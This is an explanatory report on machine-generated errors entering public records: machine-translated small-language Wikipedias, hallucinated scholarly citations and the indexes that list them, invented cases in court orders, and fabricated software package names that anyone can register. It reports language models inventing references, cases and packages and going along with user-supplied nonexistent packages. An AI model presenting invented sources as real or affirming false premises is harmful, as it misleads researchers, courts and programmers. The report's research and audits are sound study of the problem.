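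A bad machine translation usually gets past both cleaning steps, because it doesn't duplicate another article and, in Greenlandic for example, nonsense uses the same Latin letters as the real language. The script filter catches only crude failures, such as an Assamese article on Alexander Fleming that was mostly copied from the English one. Tatariya and colleagues place 113 editions in very small languages in their top quality tier, but those editions may still contain machine translation.

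### Why small languages are more exposed

For many small languages, Wikipedia is one of the few public collections of text, and sometimes the largest one online. Its errors therefore make up a much larger share of the available training text than errors in English Wikipedia do, because there is so much other English text. People then use translation programs trained on these errors to write more articles, and there are few speakers to stop them.

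Wikipedia's importance as training data varies a great deal between languages, though. About a million people speak Yiddish, which has a rich printed literature and busy web forums. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) assembled a Yiddish training corpus from books, forums and news sites, with Wikipedia supplying only 0.3% of the words. The feedback loop through Wikipedia is likely to be much weaker for Yiddish than for a language whose speakers publish almost nothing online.

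Wikipedia can also influence which other pages a developer collects. Tatariya and colleagues point out that a widely used program for sorting web crawls by language was trained on Wikipedia. If an edition consists mostly of bad translations, such a program could treat machine-translated web pages as normal examples of the language. This risk is plausible, but the audit did not test it.

### Does translated text make models worse?

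Translation programs produce poor Greenlandic, but they might do so even if Greenlandic Wikipedia had never existed, because they have so little text to learn from. The committee's decision does not identify any error that passed from the site into a later program. The meaningless words in the Greenlandic articles would be distinctive enough to trace into later programs.

Katz and colleagues come closer to showing an effect for Yiddish. They audited the Yiddish part of mC4, a large public corpus built from web crawls. To find machine-translated pages, they looked for web addresses that suggested a page was one of many automatic versions of the same site. They also ran a language-identification program and checked hundreds of websites by hand.

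| Yiddish pages in mC4 | Share |
|---|---|
| From known Yiddish sources | 42.2% |
| Machine-translated | 29.8% |
| Hebrew mistaken for Yiddish | 21.9% |
| Other | 6.2% |

The machine-translated share is a minimum. These pages also differ from real Yiddish in vocabulary. Yiddish is a Germanic language with many everyday words from Hebrew and Aramaic. Such words made up 10.2% of the text from genuine sources but only 3.6% of the machine-translated text.

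Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has the same weakness. When Katz and colleagues had it translate 5,287 English sentences into Yiddish, 1.6% of its content words were of Hebrew or Aramaic origin, compared with 6.2% in the human versions. It often used Germanic alternatives, such as those for "family" and "face". After the team trained Llama further on their own corpus, the figure rose to 4.7%. A standard automatic score for translation quality barely reflects this loss, so a developer could easily miss it.

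This fits the idea that Llama learned its Yiddish partly from machine translations, but scarce data could also explain it. Llama was trained on a great deal of German, and a model trained on little Yiddish might well use words that resemble German ones. The retrained model doesn't show which explanation is right, because it was trained on more Yiddish as well as cleaner Yiddish. A fairer test would retrain a second copy of Llama on the same amount of machine-translated Yiddish.

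*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) did hold the amount of text constant, though the models were learning English rather than a small language. Kunz trained small models on English that another model had translated from 24 languages, and compared them with models trained on text originally written in English. The main measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. With 100 megabytes of training text, the model trained on original English scored 29.1 on ordinary English web pages. Among the models trained on translations, the best, from Swedish, scored 38.2, and the worst, from Upper Sorbian, a small Slavic language in Germany, scored 79.4.

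A shortage of text can't explain this gap, since all the models had about the same amount. Models trained on worse translations also did worse, with a correlation of about 0.8 in magnitude. Some of the gap may come from subject matter, because the native model's training text came from the same collection as the test pages, while the translated pages covered topics that Swedish or Sorbian speakers write about. On a grammar test, three of the models trained on translations slightly beat the model trained on native text when each had 100 megabytes of text, but none did with ten times as much. Machine translation into English is unusually good, so the damage could be greater in a small language.

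The best evidence on the other side comes from Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, who translated English text into Indonesian and Tamil with a free translation program. They trained some models only on native text and others only on the translations. They then gave the second group a limited amount of native text as well. These are the scores of their largest models, in percent:

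| Test | Native text only | Translations only | Translations, then native text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian grammar | 57.4 | 49.7 | 54.5 |
| Tamil grammar | 70.9 | 62.8 | 72.8 |
| Tamil sentiment | 86.2 | 90.6 | 92.1 |
| Indonesian toxicity | 54.7 | 45.2 | 48.3 |

The Indonesian model trained only on translations did no better on the grammar test than guessing, which would score 50%. It also did badly at recognising toxic language, which depends on knowing the culture. But training on translations and then on native text often worked very well. The Tamil model in the last column beat the native-only model on both Tamil tests, with half as much native text. The sentiment scores may overstate its advantage, because the researchers prepared all the models for that test with translated examples, but this doesn't affect its advantage in predicting native text.

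Machine-translated text can help a model when there is little else to train on, and some developers now produce it for training. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a machine-translated training corpus in ten languages, including Welsh and Swahili.

These results don't show that the Greenlandic articles are good training data. Velasco and Roque started from selected English text, filtered the translations, and knew exactly which text was translated, so they could train a model on it first and then use native text to correct the patterns it had picked up. A developer who downloads a small Wikipedia gets translated and native text mixed together without labels. The experiments tested grammar, word prediction and simple classification, but not whether a model would learn factual errors, such as the claim that Canada has 41 inhabitants.

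Together, the experiments suggest that bad translations affect what models learn, and that a shortage of native text is often the bigger problem. The claim that Wikipedia's errors have made translation into Greenlandic worse is plausible, but none of this evidence establishes it.

### What to do with a bad edition

Closing an edition stops the supply of bad articles but doesn't remove copies that developers have already downloaded. Closure still seems the right choice for Greenlandic, which had nobody to replace the bad articles. The committee's decision moves any remaining content to the Wikimedia Incubator, a test site for proposed editions, so speakers could still revive the project. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) describes such a revival in Nawat, a language of El Salvador. The project lay dormant in the Incubator for years until a group of people took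 it up and organised technical training. It became an official edition in January 2026, after 16 years.

Deleting the bad articles and starting again keeps the edition open, but Wehr's experience shows that this achieves little without other writers. Someone who reads the language has to check new contributions. By 2021 the Low German edition had more than 21,000 articles per administrator.

Deletion can also harm training. Tatariya and colleagues trained small models in 50 languages on Wikipedia text before and after cleaning, and most scores on a topic-classification test changed by less than five points. Cebuano, a Philippine language whose edition is almost entirely bot-written, gained 12 points, while Acehnese, an Indonesian language, lost 12 because its edition had only 13,000 articles and the cleaning removed more than half of them. When the team instead used the cleaned text to adapt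 a model already trained on other languages, Acehnese gained eight points. Developers may therefore need to combine strict cleaning with a multilingual model.

Editions can also restrict Wikipedia's built-in translation tool. This would make careless translation less convenient, but anyone could still paste in text from Google Translate. English Wikipedia asks translators to know the language of the original article. A small edition needs to require instead that they know the language they are translating into, and only another speaker of that language can tell whether they do.

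The most promising remedy is for speakers to add good text, and the Inari Saami edition is the best example. Inari Saami, a language of northern Finland, has only several hundred speakers, but MIT Technology Review reported that its Wikipedia has more than 6,000 articles and that a fluent speaker checks each one. The edition succeeds because an organised group of speakers wants a written record of the language and values quality over size. This commitment is hard to create from outside, as the Greenlandic enthusiasts found.

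Good text can also come from outside Wikipedia. Katz and colleagues got most of their Yiddish text from about 12,000 scanned books containing some 720 million words. Languages with little printed literature don't have that option, and their speakers may not be able to type them easily. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* counts more than 6,000 living languages that mainstream devices, browsers and applications do not support.

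## Citations to papers that do not exist, and the indexes that list them

An invented reference can look correct even to an expert, whereas a Greenlandic speaker can see at once that a badly translated article is nonsense. People usually check a reference by searching for its title, but a citation index can return a result for a paper that nobody wrote.

### How an index lists a ghost

Librarians often call a citation to a nonexistent work a ghost reference. Ghost references get into citation indexes because matching references to the works they cite is difficult even when the works are real. Tay explains that authors abbreviate journal names, misspell each other's names and leave out details, so an unmatched reference isn't necessarily fake.

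Google Scholar's citation-only entries for such references have a title and a citation count, but no abstract and usually no link to the full text. Tay suspects that a work gets an entry only after several papers have cited it. Zhao and colleagues are less sure, and designed their audit on the assumption that one citing paper may be enough.

Once Google Scholar lists a nonexistent paper, someone who searches for its title will find the entry. According to Information Matters, many researchers assume that a paper listed there must exist. But the only evidence for the entry is citations in other papers, whose authors may never have seen the work either.

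Library links can make a ghost look even more real. Some journal websites give each reference a link that looks up the work through the reader's library. According to Tay, the link for a ghost can open what looks like a normal catalogue record, from which the reader can request a copy.

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear not to create entries for papers known only from citations, but if their matching is too loose, they may attach a reference to a nonexistent paper to a real one with a similar title. The real paper then gains a false citation, and the false reference becomes harder to find.

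### An audit of 111 million references

In May 2026 Zhao and colleagues published an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv, the social science server SSRN, and a 10% random sample of recent journal articles in PubMed Central.

The audit checked whether each cited title existed, which meant leaving out references that gave no title. The supplement by Zhao and colleagues describes three steps:

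1. The team searched for each title in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small spelling differences. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed references to news articles, reports and other non-academic works, and extracted titles again where the software had garbled them. After another search, 1.54% of the references remained unmatched.
3. The team looked these up in Google Scholar. A reference passed if Google Scholar had the paper itself, a citation-only entry with at least three citations, or at least three records containing the exact title.

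A reference that fails all three steps may still be real. It could be an obscure book, or an article whose title someone translated into English. Before ChatGPT's release, the share of references that failed was fairly stable, and the team assumed that none of those failures came from language models. It therefore counted only the rise above that level as hallucinations:

hallucinated references in a month = references that month × (unmatched share − baseline share)

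The baseline month is November 2022. (The full calculation is a regression that also adjusts for changes in which journals people cite.) These are the results for August 2025:

| Collection | Hallucinated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central number appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample. The team estimates 146,932 hallucinated references in the four collections for all of 2025. That figure is less certain than it looks, because the data stop in August and the team projected September through December from an exponential growth curve. Even if the count had stayed at its August level of about 12,700 a month, those four months would make up about a third of the total.

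The method estimates how many references are fake, but not which ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.2% of references were unmatched before ChatGPT and 0.6% are unmatched now. The excess is 0.4 percentage points, so an unmatched reference now has a two-in-three chance of being a hallucination. If an editor accused someone of citing a fake paper every time a reference was unmatched, a third of the accusations would be wrong.

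The unmatched share could also have risen for other reasons, for example because databases are slow to add the newest papers. To test the estimates, eight students searched by hand, without AI tools, for 100 unmatched references from each collection. In all four collections, the share that turned out not to exist agreed with the team's prediction. Samples of 100 have a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points, but they are enough to rule out database problems as the cause of most of the rise.

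There is also good evidence that language models caused much of the rise. Fields on arXiv whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing tend to have more hallucinated references, with a correlation of 0.44. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out. Zhao and colleagues suggest the delay may reflect the later arrival of AI research assistants that search the web and compile references automatically.

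Citations to nonexistent papers are spread across too many authors for a few reckless ones to account for the total. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references are unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share in which up to a tenth are unmatched rose by 3.6 points. This is consistent with many authors accepting a chatbot's suggestions and checking only some of them. These authors tend to be less experienced. On arXiv papers with hallucinated references, the last-named authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers.

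The audit probably undercounts false references, because one that pairs a real title with invented authors passes every step. Zhao and colleagues think such cases are relatively rare, but Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found many in computing education. They confirmed 30 hallucinated references by hand, and 17 of these had real titles but false details, always including some or all of the authors. One credited a well-known paper on AI code generation to three prominent researchers who had not written it. The team deliberately looked for mismatched authors, so 17 out of 30 isn't a general rate, but it suggests that checking titles alone misses many false references.

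### One paper in 277

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led another large audit, of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, published as a letter in *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), in 2023 about one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent paper. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

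The figure of one in 277, or 0.36%, is a share of papers, while the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues report for PubMed Central is a share of references, so the two are not directly comparable. Papers in the PubMed Central sample have about 51 references on average. If 0.27% of references were hallucinated and they were scattered at random, about 13% of papers would contain at least one. If they always came ten to a paper, only about 1.4% of papers would. The rate per paper therefore depends on the number of hallucinated references, how they cluster, and the length of reference lists.

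The two audits' rates of fabricated references per 10,000 papers differ widely. Tay reports that Topaz's team found about 57 in early 2026, while the rate from Zhao and colleagues implies nearly 1,400 in August 2025. The number Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in that month alone is about twice the 4,046 fabricated references that Topaz's team found in its entire audit.

Most of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz's team left out. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the team verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, about 97 million of 126 million. A paper that doesn't exist has neither, unless a model invents one or software attaches another paper's number by mistake. The audit must therefore have excluded many fakes.

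A reader's comment on the Retraction Watch article describes a case that an audit can miss. An article in *Applied Materials Today*, a journal that PubMed does not index, has at least nine apparently invented references. Their listed authors include "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", and their DOIs do not resolve. The reader searched reference lists for those two names together and found more than 300 other suspicious articles.

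The count by Topaz's team is best treated as a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues gives a better idea of the total, though it could be somewhat too high. The *Lancet* audit also relied on AI to separate fabrications from formatting errors, and Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too little detail about this step. In both audits, however, the sharpest rise came in mid-2024.

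### Conference papers and a false alarm

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and some have audited the papers there. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with a hallucinated citation at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from one conference, EMNLP 2025. At the main conference on computing education, Denny and colleagues confirmed three hallucinated references in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one.

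The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found 100 hallucinated citations in 53 of them, about 1%. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, a 2026 analysis of those citations, notes that three to five reviewers had read each paper. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) estimates a higher rate, with at least two likely hallucinations in roughly 5% of papers at the same conference.

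The two audits may have defined a hallucination differently. Russinovich and colleagues count real titles with badly wrong author lists as hallucinations. GPTZero had people confirm each case, which would remove false alarms. The true share could lie anywhere between the two figures, so neither is a good basis for comparing NeurIPS with other conferences.

An automated audit can also greatly overcount fabricated citations. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of citations in 50 surveys of AI research could not be traced. A later version withdrew the claim because the software had garbled many citations when reading them from PDF files. None of the 939 citations it had flagged corresponded to a fabricated reference. A careful recheck found 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%, and 11 of those were in two papers.

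An error of this kind would affect the estimates from Zhao and colleagues much less. Software that garbles references now presumably did so before ChatGPT too, so the baseline that the team subtracts already includes these errors.

### What gets past moderators and journals

arXiv's moderators stop some hallucinated references, but 78.8% get past them. These references are far more common in the manuscripts that moderators reject, where the rate was 2.2% in August 2025. Moderators often start from the title and abstract, and they catch fake references largely because these tend to occur in manuscripts they reject for other faults.

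Journals caught an even smaller share in the preprints that the team followed to publication, where 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. The team began with 9,245 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. Of these, 3,992 had been published elsewhere by December 2025, and the team could check the 2,241 that were available in PubMed Central. The 85.3% covers only papers that journals accepted, so it excludes any preprints that journals rejected because of fake references.

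Publishers may stop many bad manuscripts. Joe Shockman, chief executive of the screening company Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that its tool finds about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers. His company sells this screening, but the claim is compatible with the 85.3%, because journals could reject many papers with fake references and still rarely correct the reference lists of those they accept.

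A journal's good reputation is only a modest safeguard against citations to nonexistent papers. Zhao and colleagues found markedly lower rates of these citations in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and higher rates in the bottom tenth. Among the journals in between, the rates ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

When Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers with fabricated references. Many publishers probably didn't know the references were fabricated because nobody had checked them.

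Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references in their four collections that could not be matched to a publication but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. That share has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Some of these references, as before 2024, are to real works that the databases lack, so the increase is the evidence of fabricated references, rather than the total.

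### How ghosts spread

Citations to nonexistent sources are much older than chatbots. *GhostCite* (2026), another audit of computer science papers, cites early studies that found them. The reference that Elsevier made up as a formatting example also kept spreading after it was exposed. Harzing (2019) writes in *The phantom reference strikes again* that newspapers in Britain, the Netherlands and Austria covered the story when the reference had nearly 400 citations. According to Harzing, it has since passed 500, although some of the new citations may come from papers about the phantom reference itself.

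Recurring misprints, like "Putaitve" in the protein databases, let researchers estimate how often people copy references. If 100 papers misprint a reference in only 20 different ways, then about 20 authors made their own mistakes and the other 80 copied someone else's. Simkin and Roychowdhury used this method to estimate that only about 20% of citers read the original. Someone can read a paper and still copy its reference from elsewhere, so the method provides better evidence of copying than of not reading.

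Tay reports that 41.5% of the 97 researchers surveyed for *GhostCite* said they paste in ready-made reference entries without checking them.

It is harder to tell how "Education governance and datafication" spread. The first two versions Williamson found differed even in their page numbers. The tracing study Digital Humanities Now featured examined 137 papers and found that nearly 30% of the references were duplicates.

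The duplicates look copied, but models could also produce the same version twice if they recombine real details as predictably as the study argues. Many other references differ, which suggests that simple copying was not the only cause. Models may have produced several versions independently, or people and models may have changed the details as they passed the reference on.

Nobody has shown that later models learn ghost references from training. Zhao and colleagues warn that this will happen, but the study they cite is about model collapse and doesn't show whether a model would learn a particular false title from a few dozen papers.

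### Bans, retractions and screening

In 2026 arXiv began threatening authors with a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Hallucinated references and chatbot remarks left in the text both count as such evidence. After the ban, arXiv will take an author's work only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted it. According to Tay, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the ban in posts on X and an interview with *Nature* rather than on a formal policy page.

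A second arXiv rule has limited authors to two submissions a month since 1 October 2026, according to 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Shanghai news site known in English as The Paper. Submissions have kept rising, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 new papers in October. Neither rule has been in force long enough for anyone to show an effect on references, and the data from Zhao and colleagues end well before both took effect.

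Most large Western publishers decide case by case how to handle fabricated references. Taylor & Francis, for example, returns a manuscript to its authors and usually rejects it if more than a small proportion of its references are suspect. Some journals are stricter. *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制* (Yue, 2026) reports that under new rules, the Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* rejects or retracts any paper in which it finds fabricated references and bars all the authors for three to five years, or permanently in serious cases.

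Editors and researchers disagree about whether journals should retract a paper over a single invented reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of leading medical journals, argue for retraction in every case, partly because it would make authors check their references. Topaz and David Resnik, a research-integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, would retract only if the reference matters to the paper's conclusions.

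The second view seems more proportionate. In Topaz's data, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and a public correction is enough to fix an incidental error. But an author who cites a nonexistent paper cannot have read it, so even one fabricated reference is a good reason to check the rest of the list. In one paper in the audit, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated.

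Newer tools may invent fewer references. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past", but none of the audits above is recent enough to test that. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better". The invented references already in papers and indexes will remain there until someone removes them.

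### What automatic lookup can and cannot catch

Software can check references cheaply. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about four cents each. A typical tool looks up a reference's DOI or title in databases such as Crossref, the main registry of DOIs for scholarly work, and compares the authors, year and journal listed there with those in the citation.

The tool has to compare all of these details. The false reference to the paper on AI code generation had the right title, conference and DOI, so software that checked only whether the DOI worked would have passed it. Tay also warns that some journals' tools check little beyond formatting and DOIs, and they miss ghost references that have no DOI.

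Most of the work in screening for fake references is dealing with false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 0.3% of references are fake, and that a tool catches 95% of the fakes but also flags 2% of the real ones. Among 10,000 references, it would flag about 28 fakes and 199 real works. Someone would have to check all of these, though only about one flag in eight would be right.

Checks for hallucinated references also produce false alarms. Denny and colleagues searched by hand for 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as hallucinations. Many other mismatches they examined came from errors in the publisher's database, which had turned the surname "Chesñevar" into "Ches nevar". Naddaf and Quill's team at *Nature* examined the 100 most suspicious of more than 4,000 publications from 2025 and found at least one invalid reference in 65 of them and none in 22. The other 13 were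 unclear.

Screening can still work if people check the citations it flags. Before the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, GPTZero scanned more than 700,000 citations in the submissions and flagged 9,000 for people to check. These came from about 1,000 manuscripts, and the organisers rejected those in which they confirmed a hallucination. A large conference can manage that much checking, though perhaps a small journal could not.

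Looking up a reference becomes a less reliable check as indexes list more nonexistent papers. Under the rules that Zhao and colleagues used, a nonexistent paper with two citations in Google Scholar could fail, but one with three would pass. They set the threshold at three so that a newly hallucinated reference would not pass on the strength of its own citation, but this offers no protection against references that other people have copied, and the most copied are the most likely to pass.

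A stricter tool could ignore citation-only entries and require the work itself or a registered DOI. This would catch most nonexistent papers, but it would also flag many real books, older papers and articles from small non-English journals. I think the best compromise is to treat a citation-only entry as unresolved and ask the citing author for a copy of the work.

Publishers' software may also help invented references pass checks. The reader who searched for "J. Doe" suspects that publishers or PubMed Central add most PubMed numbers to reference lists automatically. If the software matches too loosely, an invented reference can get the number of a real paper and would then pass a later check that looked only for a working number.

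Looking up a citation also doesn't show whether an existing work is any good. An AI-generated paper on a preprint server has a real record whatever it contains, and a journal article has cited work on a disease that researchers had invented. Tay warns that search tools that never invent references could still pass on false ones if their databases take in enough fake papers.

The largest gap concerns real papers cited for claims they don't make. Wiki Education found this problem, known as failed verification, in most of the Wikipedia articles it flagged. Every detail of such a reference can be correct, so a lookup finds nothing wrong. Zhao and colleagues consider this error more common than invented titles. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate and biased AI citations are the "bigger and more important problem".

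Some newer tools check for these errors by comparing the citing sentence with the full text of the cited paper. One of them, SemanticCite, sorts citations into supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain. These tools need the full text, which many publishers put behind a paywall, and the language model that interprets it can make mistakes. *Science Technology and Engineering* counts deliberately citing a real paper for a claim that isn't in it as fabrication, with the same penalties as for an invented title. An editor has to read the cited paper to enforce that part of the rule.

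## Invented court cases and software packages in public registers

An invented paper can get into Google Scholar without anyone deciding to list it. A judge has to sign a court order and somebody has to register a software package, but invented cases and package names can still get in. Judges have signed orders that cite nonexistent cases, and the main software registries let anyone register almost any unclaimed name, including one that a chatbot made up.

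### From a lawyer's filing to a judge's order

American courts decide cases partly by following earlier decisions, so lawyers cite them in the papers they file. A citation usually gives a volume and page of the printed court reports, where anyone can check whether the case exists. Opposing lawyers and the judge's staff are supposed to do this. But in many state courts, the judge asks the winning side to draft the order. That side's lawyer can then copy citations from the brief into the order, and they become part of the court's reasoning when the judge signs it.

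*Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a Georgia Court of Appeals decision, describes how apparently invented cases entered a trial court's order. Nimat Shahid had moved to Texas, and her husband obtained a divorce in July 2022 after giving notice by publication, which the law allows only after a diligent search for the other spouse. In October 2023 Shahid asked the trial court to reopen the case. Her husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, responded with a filing that cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The court denied Shahid's request in an order that cited two of the seven and that Lynch seems to have drafted.

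Shahid pointed out the two fake cases on appeal. Lynch ignored this in a brief with 15 citations. Seven were to cases that appear not to exist, and four were to real cases that had nothing to do with the point. Lynch used one of the invented cases to support a request for legal fees. The appeals court threw out the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could.

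The evidence that AI invented these cases is circumstantial, and the court said it could only speculate. Watkins notes that 73% of the brief's citations were fake, and compares this with research in which chatbots hallucinated at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. The similarity is weak evidence of AI use, because the research measured how often chatbots answered questions wrongly, not the share of fake citations in a brief.

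In a later Georgia murder case, described in *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), the trial court refused a new trial in an order largely prepared by a prosecutor whose brief had cited nonexistent cases. The prosecutor admitted using AI to draft the order, according to ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*. The Georgia Supreme Court sent the case back and barred lawyers for either side from preparing the new order, as Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* reports.

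### Two federal orders and their copies

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued faulty rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that his opinion misstated the outcomes of three cases and attributed quotes to decisions that do not contain them. About three weeks after the ruling, one of the company's lawyers wrote to the court about the errors, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

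Judge Neals later explained in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy, and that an early draft had gone onto the public docket by mistake (Neals, 2025). In August, Neals again refused to dismiss the lawsuit, *Levon v. CorMedix Inc* (Neals, 2025). A footnote in that decision mentions the withdrawn draft but not ChatGPT.

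Lawyers in another shareholder lawsuit had cited the opinion as authority before Neals withdrew it. This was apparently the suit against Outlook Therapeutics mentioned in the company's letter, as excerpted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). After their opponents pointed out some of the errors, the lawyers said they would withdraw the citation. It is unclear whether their filing repeated any of the false quotations or only relied on the opinion as a whole.

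On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, Mississippi's lawyers objected that his order misquoted the law and referred to four people who do not appear in the case. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that an early draft had been docketed by mistake. He now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and staff to print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it.

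Both judges removed the faulty text from public view so that nobody would cite it. Senator Charles Grassley, the committee's chairman, asked them to put the original orders back on the docket to preserve a transparent history. Grassley's approach seems better, provided that the court clearly marks the original as withdrawn, because copies survive anyway and anyone who finds one needs an official record to compare it with. Each clerk's office keeps a copy, and Wingate's order is also an exhibit to a later motion in the same case.

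### Fake cases in Westlaw and Lexis

Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, first had to deal with an AI-invented case in June 2023, after Judge Kevin Castel of New York fined two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Castel attached one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his decision with a do-not-cite watermark. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says both databases added the full text of the fake case, with links to the other fake cases it cited. Within days they replaced the text with an image.

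Lexis and Westlaw now put a warning at the top of any decision that discusses suspected fake citations, and they do not link those citations. Their software has sometimes mistakenly linked a fake case to a real one with the same volume and page number. On 5 June 2026, Lexis had 889 decisions with its warning and Westlaw had 797.

It is unclear whether either database carried the orders that Neals and Wingate withdrew, or how it marked the withdrawals. Lexis may well have, because it publishes some decisions before its editors review them. Its copy of Watkins's opinion, for example, opened with a notice that the text was the first available from the court and had not been editorially reviewed.

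The Varghese case has not misled courts. By June 2026 other courts had cited Castel's decision more than 260 times, but only one had cited Varghese itself, as an example of the danger. That count doesn't cover lawyers' filings or chatbot answers, where a repeated fake would be harder to find. In none of the examples above did a chatbot or an unrelated lawyer repeat an invented case from a court's record.

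### Counting the incidents

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-hallucinated material. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The American total had been 1,058 at the start of June. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. In mid-November, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) still put the worldwide total at "more than 2,000".

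Charlotin says that the database does not track all fake citations in court filings. It also provides little evidence of how many have become part of a court's reasoning, since a typical entry describes a fake that somebody caught in time. Only about 20 American entries involve neither lawyers nor people representing themselves, and only some of those involve judges. The role of AI is also often inferred, and for 466 of the 587 lawyer entries the database lists the tool as "implied" or "unidentified".

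### Package names that models invent

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are bundles of reusable code. They download packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, with a one-line command that contains the package's name. Coding models often include such commands in their answers, and sometimes the package doesn't exist.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement of how often language models invent package names. They used about 40,000 programming questions, roughly half from the forum Stack Overflow and half written by a language model, and collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. Churilov (2026) summarises the results in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared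 with 21.7% for open models. The team found 205,474 different invented names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model.

In April 2026, Churilov put the same questions to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer much worse than the others. However, the best of the five only matched the best model of 2024. Developers have released stronger models since April, and Churilov did not test models that can look packages up before answering.

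Smaller models still hallucinate packages much more often than larger ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that the package hallucination rate fell from 47.9% in a smaller version of Qwen to 27.6% in a larger one, with similar drops in two other model families.

Invented packages are easy to overcount. Churilov had to lower every model's rate by about a fifth, mostly because many names counted as invented were correct. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code, as with "scikit-image", which programmers install under that name but write as "skimage" in their programs. In the test of eight models, counting modules that come with Python as invented would have raised the average Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3%.

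Models make many more mistakes when the user supplies the false name. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports that 16 of 17 models went along with a request for help with a package that does not exist. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls this induced hallucination, as opposed to natural hallucination, where the model invents the name itself. An induced hallucination can make an existing false name more convincing. Someone who asks one chatbot about a name that another invented may well get confirmation, as Tay did with the phantom paper on education governance.

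### When somebody registers the name

Unlike an invented paper, an invented package can become real. Anyone with an email address can register an unclaimed name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. The person may want to reserve the name, publish something useful or spread malware. Whatever the motive, users who follow the model's answer then download a package instead of getting an error message.

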